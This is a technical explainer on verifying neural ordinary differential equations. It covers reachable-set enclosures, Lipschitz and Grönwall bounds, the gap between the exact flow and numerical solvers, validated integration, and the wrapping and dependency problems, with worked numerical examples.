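# Reachability analysis and verification of neural ordinary differential equations

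## What is a neural ODE, and what is there to verify?

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that turns an input into an output by solving a differential equation. An ordinary differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes over time. In a neural ODE, a neural network computes that rate, and the output is the quantity's value after a certain time. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design. Neural ODEs have since begun to appear where a wrong output can do harm. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) mention continuous-time controllers for physical machinery and classifiers inside automated decision pipelines in *TNODEV*.

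Verifying a neural ODE means proving a statement about all the outputs it can give for a set of inputs. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, and testing covers only the ones somebody tries.

### From layers to a vector field

An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A typical layer multiplies the current vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation) to each coordinate. A residual network, or ResNet, works a little differently: each layer adds a correction to the current state z instead of replacing it. With a step size h in front of the correction, the update reads

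z_new = z + h g(z).

This is Euler's method, the simplest numerical recipe for following a differential equation. Evaluate g at the current state to get a direction and a speed, move that way for a time h, and repeat. Now let h shrink while the number of layers grows in proportion. The sequence of states approaches a smooth curve that obeys

dz/dt = g(z, t), z(0) = x,

where x is the input. The function g is the vector field. The map from x to the true solution at time t is the exact flow, written φ_t, and the model's output is z(T) = φ_T(x) for some final time T.

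The limit makes sense only if neighbouring layers are similar. *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with constant weights* (2019) treats the easiest case, where every layer has the same weights, and estimates the error between the discrete and continuous paths. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, derive a formal bound on the same error for use in safety proofs.

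People use neural ODEs in two ways, and what a proof has to cover depends on the use. One use is as a layer in a larger network. Chen and colleagues replaced the six residual blocks of a small ResNet for recognising handwritten digits with a single ODE. The test error was 0.42%, against 0.41% for the ResNet, with about 0.22 million parameters instead of 0.60 million. When the ODE is a layer, the end time T is a constant fixed before training. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) note in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* that designers typically set it to 1. Only the value at T matters, since the path leading to it has no meaning of its own.

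The other use is to model something that actually changes over time, such as a vehicle's motion or the condition of a patient who is measured at irregular intervals. Here the user picks the time horizon, and the whole path matters, because a car that is at a safe distance at second ten may have hit something at second four.

(In both uses a program computes the path with a numerical solver, whose output differs slightly from the exact flow.)

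### Reachable sets and enclosures

A verification problem starts from an initial set X₀, which contains every input or starting state that the proof must cover. It might be all images within a small distance of a given image, or all positions that a sensor reading allows. The reachable set at time t is everything the flow makes of it:

R(t) = { φ_t(x) : x in X₀ }.

For most neural ODEs, nobody can write down R(t). Methods therefore compute an enclosure, a set with a manageable shape that is meant to contain R(t). *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) defines a reach tube as a sequence of time-stamped enclosures. Such a sequence may not cover the times between the stamps. A deterministic tube that also covers those times is a flowpipe, which is required for the moving car example.

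A method is sound if its enclosure contains every reachable state. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues instead use "complete" for a computed set that contains all the reachable points and no others, and they describe their own approach as sound and incomplete in that sense. Their formula for the reachable set at the final time ranges over the whole interval up to that time, so read literally, it describes the states along the whole path rather than only those at the endpoint.

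Most verification work on neural ODEs concerns two properties. For a classifier, the property is local robustness, which means that the model gives the same label to every input in a ball around a given input. For images, the ball usually contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a fixed amount. *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* reports that strong adversarial attacks (searches for a small change that flips the label) succeeded against neural ODEs, which people had thought were inherently more robust than other networks.

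For a dynamical model, the property to verify is safety. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) call a model safe when no trajectory from the initial set reaches an undesirable state. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues checked the safety of an adaptive cruise control, once with the original model of the car and twice with neural ODEs that had learned the car's behaviour from simulations. In each case, the computed distances between the two cars never overlapped the safe distance.

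Robustness has the same form if the unsafe set is defined as the outputs where some other label scores at least as high. Verifying either property then means checking whether the reachable set intersects the unsafe set. A sound enclosure contains the reachable set, so if the enclosure does not intersect the unsafe set, the property holds. If the enclosure does intersect it, the property may or may not hold, as a small example shows.

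In a state space with two coordinates, the field g(z) = (−z₂, z₁) rotates every point anticlockwise about the origin. Suppose the initial set is the square with z₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and z₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. At time π/4 the flow has rotated it by 45 degrees, so the reachable set is the same square standing on one corner, centred at (0.707, 0.707). If the method can store only boxes with sides parallel to the axes, the smallest box that contains this set runs from 0.566 to 0.849 in both coordinates. It has twice the area of the square, and the extra area is in the box's four corners.

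Suppose a state is unsafe if both coordinates are at least 0.8. The upper right corner of the box overlaps the unsafe region, but no trajectory reaches that region, because z₁ + z₂ is at most 1.556 on the tilted square and an unsafe state needs a sum of at least 1.6. If the threshold is 0.75 instead, the system is unsafe, because the point (0.77, 0.77) is reachable. The same box overlaps the unsafe region in both cases, so the overlap only justifies the answer "unknown".

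After an "unknown" result, one can either search for a trajectory that enters the unsafe set, which would refute the property, or tighten the enclosure, for instance by splitting the initial set. If the initial square is cut into four equal squares and each is rotated and enclosed in its own box, at least one coordinate stays below 0.778 in every box. This proves the property for the threshold of 0.8. NNV, a verification tool that accepts neural ODEs among other networks, uses both approaches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that it first searches for counterexamples and, if it finds none, turns to reachability analysis with iterative refinement. Tools built specifically for neural ODEs were slow to adopt refinement of the input set. Sayed and colleagues observe in presenting TNODEV that these tools made only one reachability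 call.

### What a Lipschitz field guarantees

Almost every method depends on one assumption about the field. The function g is Lipschitz continuous in z if there is a constant L such that

‖g(z, t) − g(y, t)‖ ≤ L ‖z − y‖

for all states z and y and all times t, where ‖·‖ measures length. Two nearby states then have nearly the same velocity. Common networks satisfy this. For activations whose slope never exceeds 1, such as tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero), the product of the norms of the weight matrices is a valid L, though often a much larger one than necessary.

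If g is also continuous in t, the equation has exactly one solution from each starting point, forwards and backwards in time. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, point out that this still holds for ReLU networks, despite their kinks. It follows that trajectories never cross. If two of them met at some time, the equation run backwards from the meeting point would have a single solution, so the two would have shared a starting point all along. (A path may well pass through a place where another path was earlier. What cannot happen is that both are there at the same time.)

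This limits what a neural ODE can compute. Dupont and colleagues give a one-dimensional example, a function that sends −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. The two paths would have to swap places on a line, so their difference would go from 2 to −2 and pass through zero, where the paths cross. When they trained an ODE flow on this function, it sent every input to zero, the compromise with the least squared error. A residual network can compute the function because it moves in discrete steps. With g(z) = −2z, a single Euler step of size 1 gives z − 2z = −z, which is the swap, while the exact flow only shrinks z to about 0.135 of its value. Properties of the exact flow therefore need not hold for a solver's steps, although small enough steps do prevent crossing. *CortexODE* (2022) proves that a solver's map is one-to-one, with a continuous inverse, when a quantity built from the step size h and L stays below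 1. For Euler's method that quantity is hL, which equals 2 in the example.

The exact flow is always a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous, sends different inputs to different outputs, and has a continuous inverse (the flow run backwards). It can stretch and bend a region but cannot tear it, pierce it or glue parts of it together. Dupont and colleagues show that a neural ODE followed by a linear output layer therefore cannot separate a disc from a ring that surrounds it. In their two-dimensional experiments, the model did eventually fit points sampled from the disc and the ring, because the flow could squeeze one group of points through the gaps in the other. A verifier, however, must account for the whole region, including the thin, severely stretched parts between the samples.

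A homeomorphism also maps the boundary of a compact (closed and bounded) set onto the boundary of its image, and the interior onto the interior, as *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023) explains. The boundary of X₀ therefore becomes the boundary of R(t), and a method can follow the boundary alone. The boundary of an n-dimensional box consists of 2n faces, each of which has zero width in one dimension and is therefore a smaller set to enclose than the full box. Gruenbacher and colleagues use this fact when searching for the reachable state farthest from the centre of their enclosure, because if the initial set is a ball, that state must have started on the ball's surface. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) use it to tighten interval bounds in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*.

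With this shortcut, proving that the boundary of R(t) avoids an unsafe set is not enough, because the unsafe set can lie wholly inside R(t). The enclosure of the boundary has to be filled in so that it also covers the interior. A box or any other convex set that contains the boundary already does, because a straight line through an interior point of R(t) leaves R(t) on both sides through boundary points, and a convex set that contains those two points contains everything between them.

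### How far apart two paths can drift

Uniqueness keeps trajectories from meeting, and Grönwall's bound limits how far they can separate. Later arguments use a version of the bound that also allows one of the paths to satisfy the equation only approximately.

Let z follow the field exactly. Let y start within δ of z, and let its velocity differ from g(y, t) by at most ε at every moment. Write r(t) for the distance between them. There are two reasons for r to grow. The paths are in different places, where the velocities can differ by up to L r, and y departs from the field by up to ε. Hence

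dr/dt ≤ L r + ε.

Multiply both sides by e^(−Lt) and rearrange: the rate of change of e^(−Lt) r is at most ε e^(−Lt). Integrate from 0 to t, and then multiply by e^(Lt). For L greater than zero the result is

r(t) ≤ δ e^(Lt) + ε (e^(Lt) − 1)/L.

Dupont and colleagues state the case ε = 0, which implies that the flow is continuous. This case also gives a crude reach tube. If the initial states lie in a ball of radius δ, then the states at time t lie in a ball of radius δ e^(Lt) around the point that the original centre has reached.

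The ε term can represent the error of a numerical method, once the solver's points have been joined into a continuous path, or the difference between a learned vector field and that of the real system. Abate and colleagues start from known dynamics, fit a neural network to them with a formally certified error bound, and verify the neural ODE with an added disturbance as large as that bound. If this enlarged model is safe, so is the original system. A network trained on measurements comes with no certified ε, and finding one is difficult.

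The bound's exponential growth limits its usefulness. With L = 2, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the two paths are at most 0.077 apart at time 1, which may be good enough, but at time 5 the bound is about 231. Real trajectories may stay much closer together than the bound allows. The rotating field above has L = 1 and preserves all distances, while the bound allows them to grow by a factor of 2.19 by time π/4 and about 22,000 by time 10. The bound can be this loose because L measures only how strongly the field can vary, not whether the variation pushes states apart, turns them or draws them together.

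### Intervals, and sets that pass through layers

Interval arithmetic is the most basic way to compute an enclosure. It replaces each number by a range and each operation by a rule for ranges. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]; their difference is [a − d, b − c]; their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. An increasing function, such as ReLU or tanh, is applied to the two endpoints. These rules can push a box through a whole network, and the result is sound provided that the computer rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. However, the rules treat ranges as independent even when they come from the same variable, so the enclosure can be too wide. If x lies in [0, 1], the rules put x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. For the turned square, they give 0.707 × ([0.9, 1.1] − [−0.1, 0.1]) = [0.566, 0.849] for z₁ and the same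 range for z₂, which is the box with the wasted corners. Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, tightens the bounds for ordinary networks by bounding groups of consecutive layers as well as single layers, then intersecting the results.

For an ODE layer, interval arithmetic applied to g only bounds the velocity over a box, and a method must still turn those bounds into bounds on position.

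Models in use are rarely a single ODE. An image classifier may have convolutional layers, then an ODE, then a linear layer that produces the scores. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define a general neural ODE, or GNODE, as any finite sequence of neural ODEs and ordinary network layers that includes at least one neural ODE. This definition covers augmented neural ODEs, which Dupont and colleagues propose as a remedy for the crossing problem. In an augmented neural ODE, an initial layer appends extra coordinates, all zero, so that paths can go around one another. The definition also covers a neural network that controls a machine, if a neural ODE describes the machine, because unrolling the feedback loop for a fixed number of control steps turns the controller and machine into alternating layers.

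Reachability analysis of a GNODE works one layer at a time, beginning with the initial set. At an ordinary layer, it encloses the image of the current set under that layer's function. At an ODE layer, it encloses the set of states reachable after the layer's integration time. Each enclosure becomes the input set for the next layer. If every step is sound, the whole analysis is sound, because each enclosure contains the true state after that layer, and the next step accounts for every state in the enclosure. NNVODE, the tool that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built, works this way and converts the set to a different shape when the next kind of layer requires it.

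The extra points in the box also widen the bounds computed for later layers. Suppose an output layer follows the rotating field and computes z₁ + z₂. Over the tilted square, the sum lies between 1.273 and 1.556. Over the box, it lies between 1.131 and 1.697, a range twice as wide, so the check fails to verify that the output stays below 1.6 even though it does. Analyzing the output layer more precisely would not help, because nothing in the box distinguishes the extra points in its corners from the reachable ones.

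The boundary shortcut is also limited to the ODE layer. A ReLU layer sends every negative number to zero and can collapse a whole region to a point, so the image of the boundary no longer has to surround the image of the interior. Augmentation undermines the shortcut even within the ODE layer. Appending zeros to the input turns the initial set into a thin sheet in a higher-dimensional space, where it has no interior and every point is on the boundary.

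## Does the proof concern the exact solution or the solver's output?

The reachable sets described so far are those of the exact flow, which no computer evaluates for a typical neural ODE. In practice, a numerical solver takes finitely many steps and returns an approximation. The solver map takes each input to that approximation. It is also an idealisation, because it is defined over the real numbers, while the program rounds after almost every operation. "The model" can therefore mean the exact flow, the solver map in real arithmetic, or the floating-point program. The three often agree to several digits, but a proof about one does not cover another without a bound on their difference.

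### How a solver takes a step

Where Euler's method evaluates the field once per step, Runge-Kutta methods evaluate it several times within the step and average the results. The best-known one, RK4, computes (for a field that does not depend on time)

k₁ = g(z), k₂ = g(z + h k₁/2), k₃ = g(z + h k₂/2), k₄ = g(z + h k₃),

z_new = z + (h/6)(k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄).

Here k₁ is the velocity at the start, k₂ and k₃ estimate it halfway, and k₄ estimates it at the end. *Training Neural ODEs Using Fully Discretized Simultaneous Optimization* (2025) notes that Runge-Kutta methods are the default in torchdiffeq and Diffrax, two libraries for solving neural ODEs.

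The local truncation error is the difference between one solver step and the exact flow over the same time from the same point. By Taylor's theorem, each coordinate of this error for Euler's method is h²/2 times the same coordinate of the acceleration at some moment during the step. The acceleration is g′(z)g(z), where g′ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of g. A method has order p if its local error is at most C h^(p+1) for some constant C. Euler's method has order 1 and RK4 has order 4.

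Grönwall's bound turns this into a bound on the global error, the error at the end. Let e_k be the distance between the solver's state and the true state after k steps. During the next step the exact flow multiplies the old error by at most e^(Lh), and the solver adds a new local error:

e_(k+1) ≤ e^(Lh) e_k + C h^(p+1), e_0 = 0.

Over N = T/h steps the errors form a geometric sum, so

e_N ≤ C h^(p+1) (e^(LT) − 1)/(e^(Lh) − 1) ≤ C h^p (e^(LT) − 1)/L.

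The last expression is the ε term of Grönwall's bound with ε = C h^p. One power of h disappears because a smaller step size requires more steps.

The solver's order of convergence depends on the field being smooth enough. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) requires an activation function with p continuous derivatives to rely on order p, and ReLU does not have even one. A rate also leaves the constant unspecified, while a safety proof needs a numerical error bound for the step size in use. *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with constant weights* proves only a rate: the gap between training an N-layer ResNet and training the neural ODE, measured in expected weights and expected loss, shrinks as 1/N.

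### One equation, several answers

If dx/dt = −5x on the time interval [0, 1] and x starts anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1], the exact flow multiplies x by e^(−5) over the interval. One Euler step of size h multiplies x by 1 − 5h, which is −1.5 for h = 0.5 and 0.5 for h = 0.1.

| Object | Final interval |
|---|---|
| Exact flow | ±0.00067 |
| Euler, step 0.5 | ±0.225 |
| Euler, step 0.1 | ±0.0001 |
| RK4, step 0.5 | ±0.042 |
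| RK4, step 0.1 | ±0.00068 |

The exact flow and the solver's output can each satisfy a specification that the other violates. For example, if the output must stay within ±0.01, the exact flow satisfies the specification and a correct verifier can prove it, but a deployed model that takes two Euler steps violates it by a wide margin. If the output must instead stay within ±0.0005, the Euler model with step 0.1 satisfies the specification and the exact flow does not.

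Some properties of the exact solution carry over to the solver's output. *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) points out that every stage of an explicit Runge-Kutta step is zero where the field is zero, so an equilibrium of the flow is an exact fixed point of the solver map at any step size. But nearby states that approach the equilibrium under the flow may not do so under the solver. In the example, zero is an equilibrium for all five rows of the table. The flow draws every state towards zero, while Euler's method with step 0.5 pushes every nonzero state away from it.

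The general error bound is far too pessimistic to help much here. For h = 0.1, with C = 1.25 and L = 5, the bound is about 3.7, while the actual error is below 0.0006. As with the rotating field, L alone makes the bound this loose.

There are two ways to ensure that a proof applies to the intended object. The first is to enclose either the exact flow or the solver map, then widen the enclosure by a proven bound on the integration error so that it covers both. The second is to analyse the solver map directly, without considering the exact flow.

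### Validated integration

An ordinary solver returns a value, sometimes with an estimate of its error. A validated integrator returns a set that provably contains the exact solution. Suppose the states at the start of a step lie in a set Z. The integrator guesses a box B and checks that

Z + [0, h] · g(B) ⊆ B,

where g(B) is an interval bound on the velocity over B. If the inclusion holds, every trajectory from Z stays in B for the whole step. The integrator can then take an Euler step and bound what Euler's method leaves out:

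φ_h(Z) ⊆ Z + h g(Z) + (h²/2)(g′g)(B).

Outward rounding, as in interval arithmetic, keeps the integrator's own rounding errors inside the set too.

In the example, let Z = [−0.1, 0.1] and h = 0.1, and guess B = [−0.2, 0.2]. The velocity over B lies in [−1, 1], so the check succeeds. The Euler part, written as 0.5x, gives ±0.05, and the remainder, 0.125 times B, adds ±0.025. After one step the enclosure is ±0.075, while the true set is about ±0.061. After ten steps the enclosure is ±0.0056, which is about eight times as wide as the true set but still proves that the exact flow is within ±0.01 at that time.

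Adding terms to the Taylor series makes the remainder smaller. Runge-Kutta methods also have validated versions, and *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) cites a 2016 article on them by Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot.

A validated integrator encloses the exact flow, even though it takes steps much like those of an ordinary solver. Two ordinary Euler steps of size 0.5 end at ±0.225, far outside the proven ±0.0056. To cover that solver's output, the enclosure must be widened by a bound on the solver's error, and any valid bound is at least 0.224 at the ends of the initial interval.

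### From the neural ODE to the ResNet and back

Sayed and colleagues work out such a bound for the coarsest solver possible, a single Euler step of length 1. That step is a residual network with one block, y = x + g(x). They assume that g is continuously differentiable and does not depend on time. (They remark that ReLU could in principle be handled too, because the argument only needs bounded derivatives.) By Taylor's theorem,

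φ_1(x) = x + g(x) + ½ g′(z*) g(z*),

where z* is the state on the exact trajectory at some unknown moment between 0 and 1. Since nobody knows the moment, the method bounds the last term over every state that the trajectories can visit.

To verify the neural ODE, the method:

1. computes a flowpipe of the neural ODE over [0, 1];
2. bounds ½ g′g over the flowpipe, which gives an error set;
3. encloses the outputs of the ResNet;
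4. adds the error set to that enclosure, meaning every sum of a point from one and a point from the other;
5. checks whether the result lies inside the safe set.

To verify the ResNet from the neural ODE, the method encloses the neural ODE's outputs and adds the error set with its sign reversed.

The formula with a single z* is exact for one coordinate at a time, but different coordinates may need different moments. For the whole vector, the error is a weighted average of ½ g′g along the trajectory, and an average of points in a set can lie outside it if the set is not convex. In their example, Sayed and colleagues enclose all the computed error sets in one box, which is convex, so the bound there is sound.

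The example is a five-dimensional neural ODE, a fixed-point attractor with tanh activations. The inputs fill a small box, with the first two coordinates in about [0.45, 0.55] and [0.72, 0.88]. The outputs of those two coordinates must lie in [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.85]. CORA, a reachability toolbox for MATLAB, computed the flowpipe in 20 time slices. The largest possible error in any coordinate was 0.064, which was small enough to prove the property in both directions. The error term was necessary because some sampled outputs of the neural ODE fell outside the enclosure computed for the ResNet alone.

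For comparison, Sayed and colleagues adapted a bound from *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022). This bound multiplies the largest error by (e^L − 1)/L, Grönwall's factor again. With L = 3.62, the bound rises to 0.64 and neither proof succeeds. The factor accounts for errors carried forward from earlier steps, but a single step has no earlier errors, so here it only loosens the bound.

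The paper presents the result as a way to verify one model without running a verification tool on the other. This seems to overstate the benefit for the neural ODE, because both directions begin with a flowpipe of the neural ODE, and the end of that flowpipe already encloses its outputs. The result is more useful for verifying a ResNet or bounding the difference between the two models. It also covers only one Euler step. A solver normally takes many shorter steps, so a proof would have to track the errors from one step to the next.

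### Unrolling the solver into a network

The alternative is to verify the solver's output directly, which requires no new theory if the step size is fixed. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller et al., 2023) describes a solver step as a weighted sum of evaluations of the network g. Additions and multiplications by constants are linear layers, so N Euler steps form a residual network with N copies of g, all with the same weights. A verifier for ordinary networks can analyse this network, and the proof need not account for truncation error because it concerns the approximation itself.

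Unrolling the solver makes the network much deeper. RK4 evaluates g four times per step, so 20 steps produce 80 copies of g. If g has two hidden layers of 100 units, the unrolled network has 16,000 hidden units. The copies share weights, but each receives different inputs, so the verifier must bound every copy's units separately. Recurrent networks also apply one network repeatedly and have the same problem. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) finds that unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)n nodes. Verification gets exponentially harder as the network grows, so unrolling becomes infeasible for large t.

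The Euler step x + h g(x) contains x twice, so interval arithmetic can also overestimate its range, as it did for x − x. In the example with h = 0.1, it adds [−0.1, 0.1] and [−0.05, 0.05] and gets ±0.15 after one step, when the correct range is ±0.05. After ten steps it gets about ±5.8 instead of ±0.0001. Using smaller steps over the same total time widens the computed range further, toward about ±14.8.

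Verifiers that keep linear relations between quantities, such as α,β-CROWN, avoid this loss because they can combine x and −0.5x into 0.5x before inserting any numbers. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to bound the next state under the update x + 0.1·NN(x), where NN is a small ReLU network and x lies in [−1, 1]. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the input range and tries again. Repeating the one-step computation gives a reach tube. The tutorial defines its system by that update, so the tube encloses every state the system can reach, but it is not guaranteed to contain the solutions of dx/dt = NN(x) or any states between updates.

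### Why adaptive steps are harder

Many solvers adjust their step sizes as they run. A typical adaptive solver computes each step with two methods of different order and uses the difference between the results as an error estimate. If the estimate exceeds a user-set tolerance, the solver rejects the step and tries a shorter one. If the estimate is small, the next step can be longer. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026) describes the consequence as a model that adjusts its depth to the input.

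A verifier therefore has no single network to unroll. Two inputs from the same set can lead to different step sizes and numbers of steps, and because the step size varies continuously, a set of inputs generally produces infinitely many step sequences. Zeqiri and colleagues avoid this by using solvers that choose step sizes from a discrete set.

The solver map can also be discontinuous, whereas every proof about the flow assumes continuity. For example, a very simple adaptive solver for dx/dt = −5x might take Euler steps, compare each with a second-order method (Heun's), and halve the step if the two results differ by more than 0.04. With a first step of 0.2, the difference is 0.5|x|. At x = 0.08 the solver accepts the step and returns 0 at time 0.2. For x slightly above 0.08 it rejects the step, takes two steps of 0.1, and returns about 0.02. The exact value is about 0.029 in both cases.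 Real solvers are more accurate and would usually make smaller jumps, but they still either accept or reject each step. Arguments that follow only the boundary of the initial set do not apply to a map with such jumps.

The solver applies the tolerance to an estimate of the local error at each step. This does not bound the final error, because the remaining local errors may still grow by up to Grönwall's factor.

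### Models that work only with their own solver

A coarse solver can still produce a good model, because training usually adjusts the weights until the solver's output is right, whatever the exact flow does. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, later published as *ResNet After All*. They trained small neural ODE classifiers on two synthetic problems and the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Euler's method or RK4 at various fixed step sizes. They then tested the models with other step sizes and, for the Euler models, with more accurate methods.

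Models trained with coarse steps lost accuracy sharply when the test solver was more accurate than the training solver. On one synthetic problem, the numerical trajectories of a model trained with step 1/8 crossed, which trajectories of an exact flow cannot do. With step 1/256, they were smooth and did not cross. Each data set had a critical step size. For models trained with smaller steps, switching to an equally or more accurate solver made no clear difference. In training with Euler's method, the transition came between 9 and 16 evaluations of the vector field per input for MNIST, between 17 and 33 for CIFAR-10, and between 65 and 129 for concentric spheres in two dimensions. A similar transition occurred with adaptive solvers, where the tolerance takes the place of the step size.

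If a model was trained with a solver so coarse that its results depend on that solver, a flowpipe proves properties of the exact flow, while the classifier in use is the solver map. The high test accuracy was measured on the solver map, and the exact flow may classify badly. Ott and colleagues suggest running the model with a more accurate solver to see whether the accuracy drops. This check is worth doing before any verification, but it only compares labels on the tested inputs, and two solvers that agree on all of those labels can still differ near a decision boundary.

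*On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) shows that a network trained through a solver approximates a modified differential equation that depends on the solver. For a solver of order p with step size h, this equation differs from the true one by an amount of order h^p. In the experiments, the measured orders were 1.01 for Euler's method and 1.97 for the midpoint rule, close to the theoretical 1 and 2.

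In the running example, suppose we measure a real system dx/dt = −5x every 0.1 time units and fit a model dx/dt = −λx to the data using Euler steps of 0.1. The best fit satisfies 1 − 0.1λ = e^(−0.5), so λ is about 3.93. With its Euler solver, the model reproduces the measurements perfectly and ends at ±0.00067, like the real system, but the exact flow of the learned field ends at about ±0.002. A flowpipe of that exact flow would not tightly enclose either the model's actual predictions or the system's behaviour, and a more accurate solver would make the predictions worse.

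The effect is not universal. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) compares Euler's method, RK4 and the adaptive solver dopri5 on networks of width 500 and 2,000 and finds no significant difference in training, which it attributes to the relative simplicity of the system. That result covers only training, and a model that trains well with any of the three solvers can still depend on the one used to train it. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) warns that a learned system may overfit the training discretisation. It also gives conditions under which there is a learned field whose trajectory error stays within a prescribed bound for every step size below some threshold.

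### Which object each method certifies

Flowpipe tools certify the exact flow. Zeqiri and colleagues criticise the work of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues for analysing the learned dynamics without the solver, whose behaviour can affect robustness in practice. The criticism seems right for a classifier, which uses the flow only to compute a label. With a model of a physical process, the user may care about the flow itself, provided that training did not tie the vector field to a coarse solver.

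Statistical reach tubes, such as those of Gruenbacher and colleagues, also give a guarantee about the exact flow, with a stated confidence instead of certainty. But the sampled trajectories come from a numerical integrator, so the guarantee holds for the exact flow only if the integration error is negligible or the tube accounts for it.

Propagating bounds through an unrolled solver gives a proof about the solver's output for a given method and step size. The method of Zeqiri and colleagues does the same for its restricted adaptive solvers. Using a different solver at run time requires a new proof.

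Stability certificates can concern either the exact solution or the solver's output. A common certificate is a Lyapunov function, a positive function V of the state that decreases along every trajectory. Li and colleagues give a continuous-time condition on the rate of change of V and a discrete-time condition on the change of V over one update. In the example dx/dt = −5x, V = x² satisfies the continuous condition, since dV/dt = −10x², but fails the discrete condition for Euler's method with step 0.5, which multiplies V by 2.25 at each step.

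A proof could also concern the deployed floating-point program, and both that program and the verifier round their results. The verifier can account for its own rounding by rounding outward. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), PyRAT, a verifier for ordinary networks, does this at every operation, but only on a CPU, and the user can switch it off to save time. Outward rounding makes the proof sound for the network in real arithmetic, but not for the deployed program, which does its own rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) draws this distinction for neural network verifiers in general.

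With coarse steps, truncation error is usually much larger than rounding error. A common check is to halve the step size and see how much the output changes. *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* does this for its reference solutions, computed with RK4 in double precision at a step of 0.0001, and the change is below 10⁻¹². This is good evidence that both errors are tiny for those trajectories. It does not bound the errors over a whole set of inputs, and it does not cover the paper's training runs, which use single precision and a step 125 times as long.

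## Why do computed enclosures grow, and can the problem be solved exactly?

Enclosures usually widen during integration, and some of that widening is correct. Under dx/dt = x, the flow stretches [−0.1, 0.1] to about ±0.27 by time 1, and every sound enclosure must be at least that wide. The rest is overestimation, which comes from the shape a method uses to store a set, the dependence between variables that it loses, and the simpler functions it substitutes for the activations. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) lists the first two among the sources of overestimation in interval methods and notes that the bounds can become so pessimistic that the integration breaks down.

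### The wrapping effect

In the rotating field example, the initial square has width 0.2 and is centred at (1, 0). After a turn of 45 degrees, the smallest box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. An integrator that stores only boxes starts its next step from this box, including the corners that no trajectory reaches, so the next box is wider by another factor of √2. After eight steps, which make a full turn, the width has grown by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16, from 0.2 to 3.2, while every true trajectory is back where it started. The final box contains the origin, although no trajectory comes closer to it than 0.9. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) works through the same classical example, which goes back to Moore.

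Smaller steps make it worse. A turn by an angle θ multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which gives the following growth:

| Steps per full turn | Growth per step | Growth per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.414 | 16 |
| 16 | 1.307 | 72 |
| 64 | 1.093 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1.006 | 515 |

Steps of 90 degrees cause no growth, because the turned square is itself a box. For small θ, the growth per step is about 1 + θ. With N steps per turn, θ is 2π/N, and the growth over a full turn, (1 + 2π/N)^N, approaches e^(2π), about 535, as N increases. This is Grönwall's factor e^(Lt) for L = 1 and t = 2π, so an integrator that boxes the set at every tiny step does no better than this crude bound. But small steps are still useful because they reduce the Taylor remainder.

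Wrapping can also make a stable system look unstable. If we add −0.5z to the rotating field, trajectories spiral inwards and the true set shrinks to about 4% of its width each turn. With very small steps, the computed box instead grows by a factor of e^π, about 23, per turn. Nedialkov and Jackson, in *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, treat wrapping as a stability problem and look for more stable schemes for advancing the solution.

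The usual remedy is to use a shape that can turn with the flow, such as a zonotope or a Taylor model. Zhang and Yap covered the rotating square with small boxes to an accuracy of 0.02 at nine moments during a full turn. When the integrator tracked the set's orientation between steps (Lohner's method), 85 boxes were enough at each moment. Without this tracking, the number of boxes kept rising.

### Lost dependence and relaxed activations

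*Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) distinguishes wrapping, which happens when a method stores a result, from the dependency problem, which happens earlier, when the method calculates with two related quantities as if they were independent. For example, interval arithmetic can put x − x in [−1, 1]. Wrapping cannot occur in one dimension, because a continuous function maps an interval to an interval, which can be stored exactly. The growth to ±5.8 in the unrolled Euler network for dx/dt = −5x therefore came entirely from the dependency problem.

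This error can occur at many points in a neural network because all the units in a layer take the same inputs. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its range for x in [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] because it allows both terms to equal 1 at once, although at least one of them is always 0.

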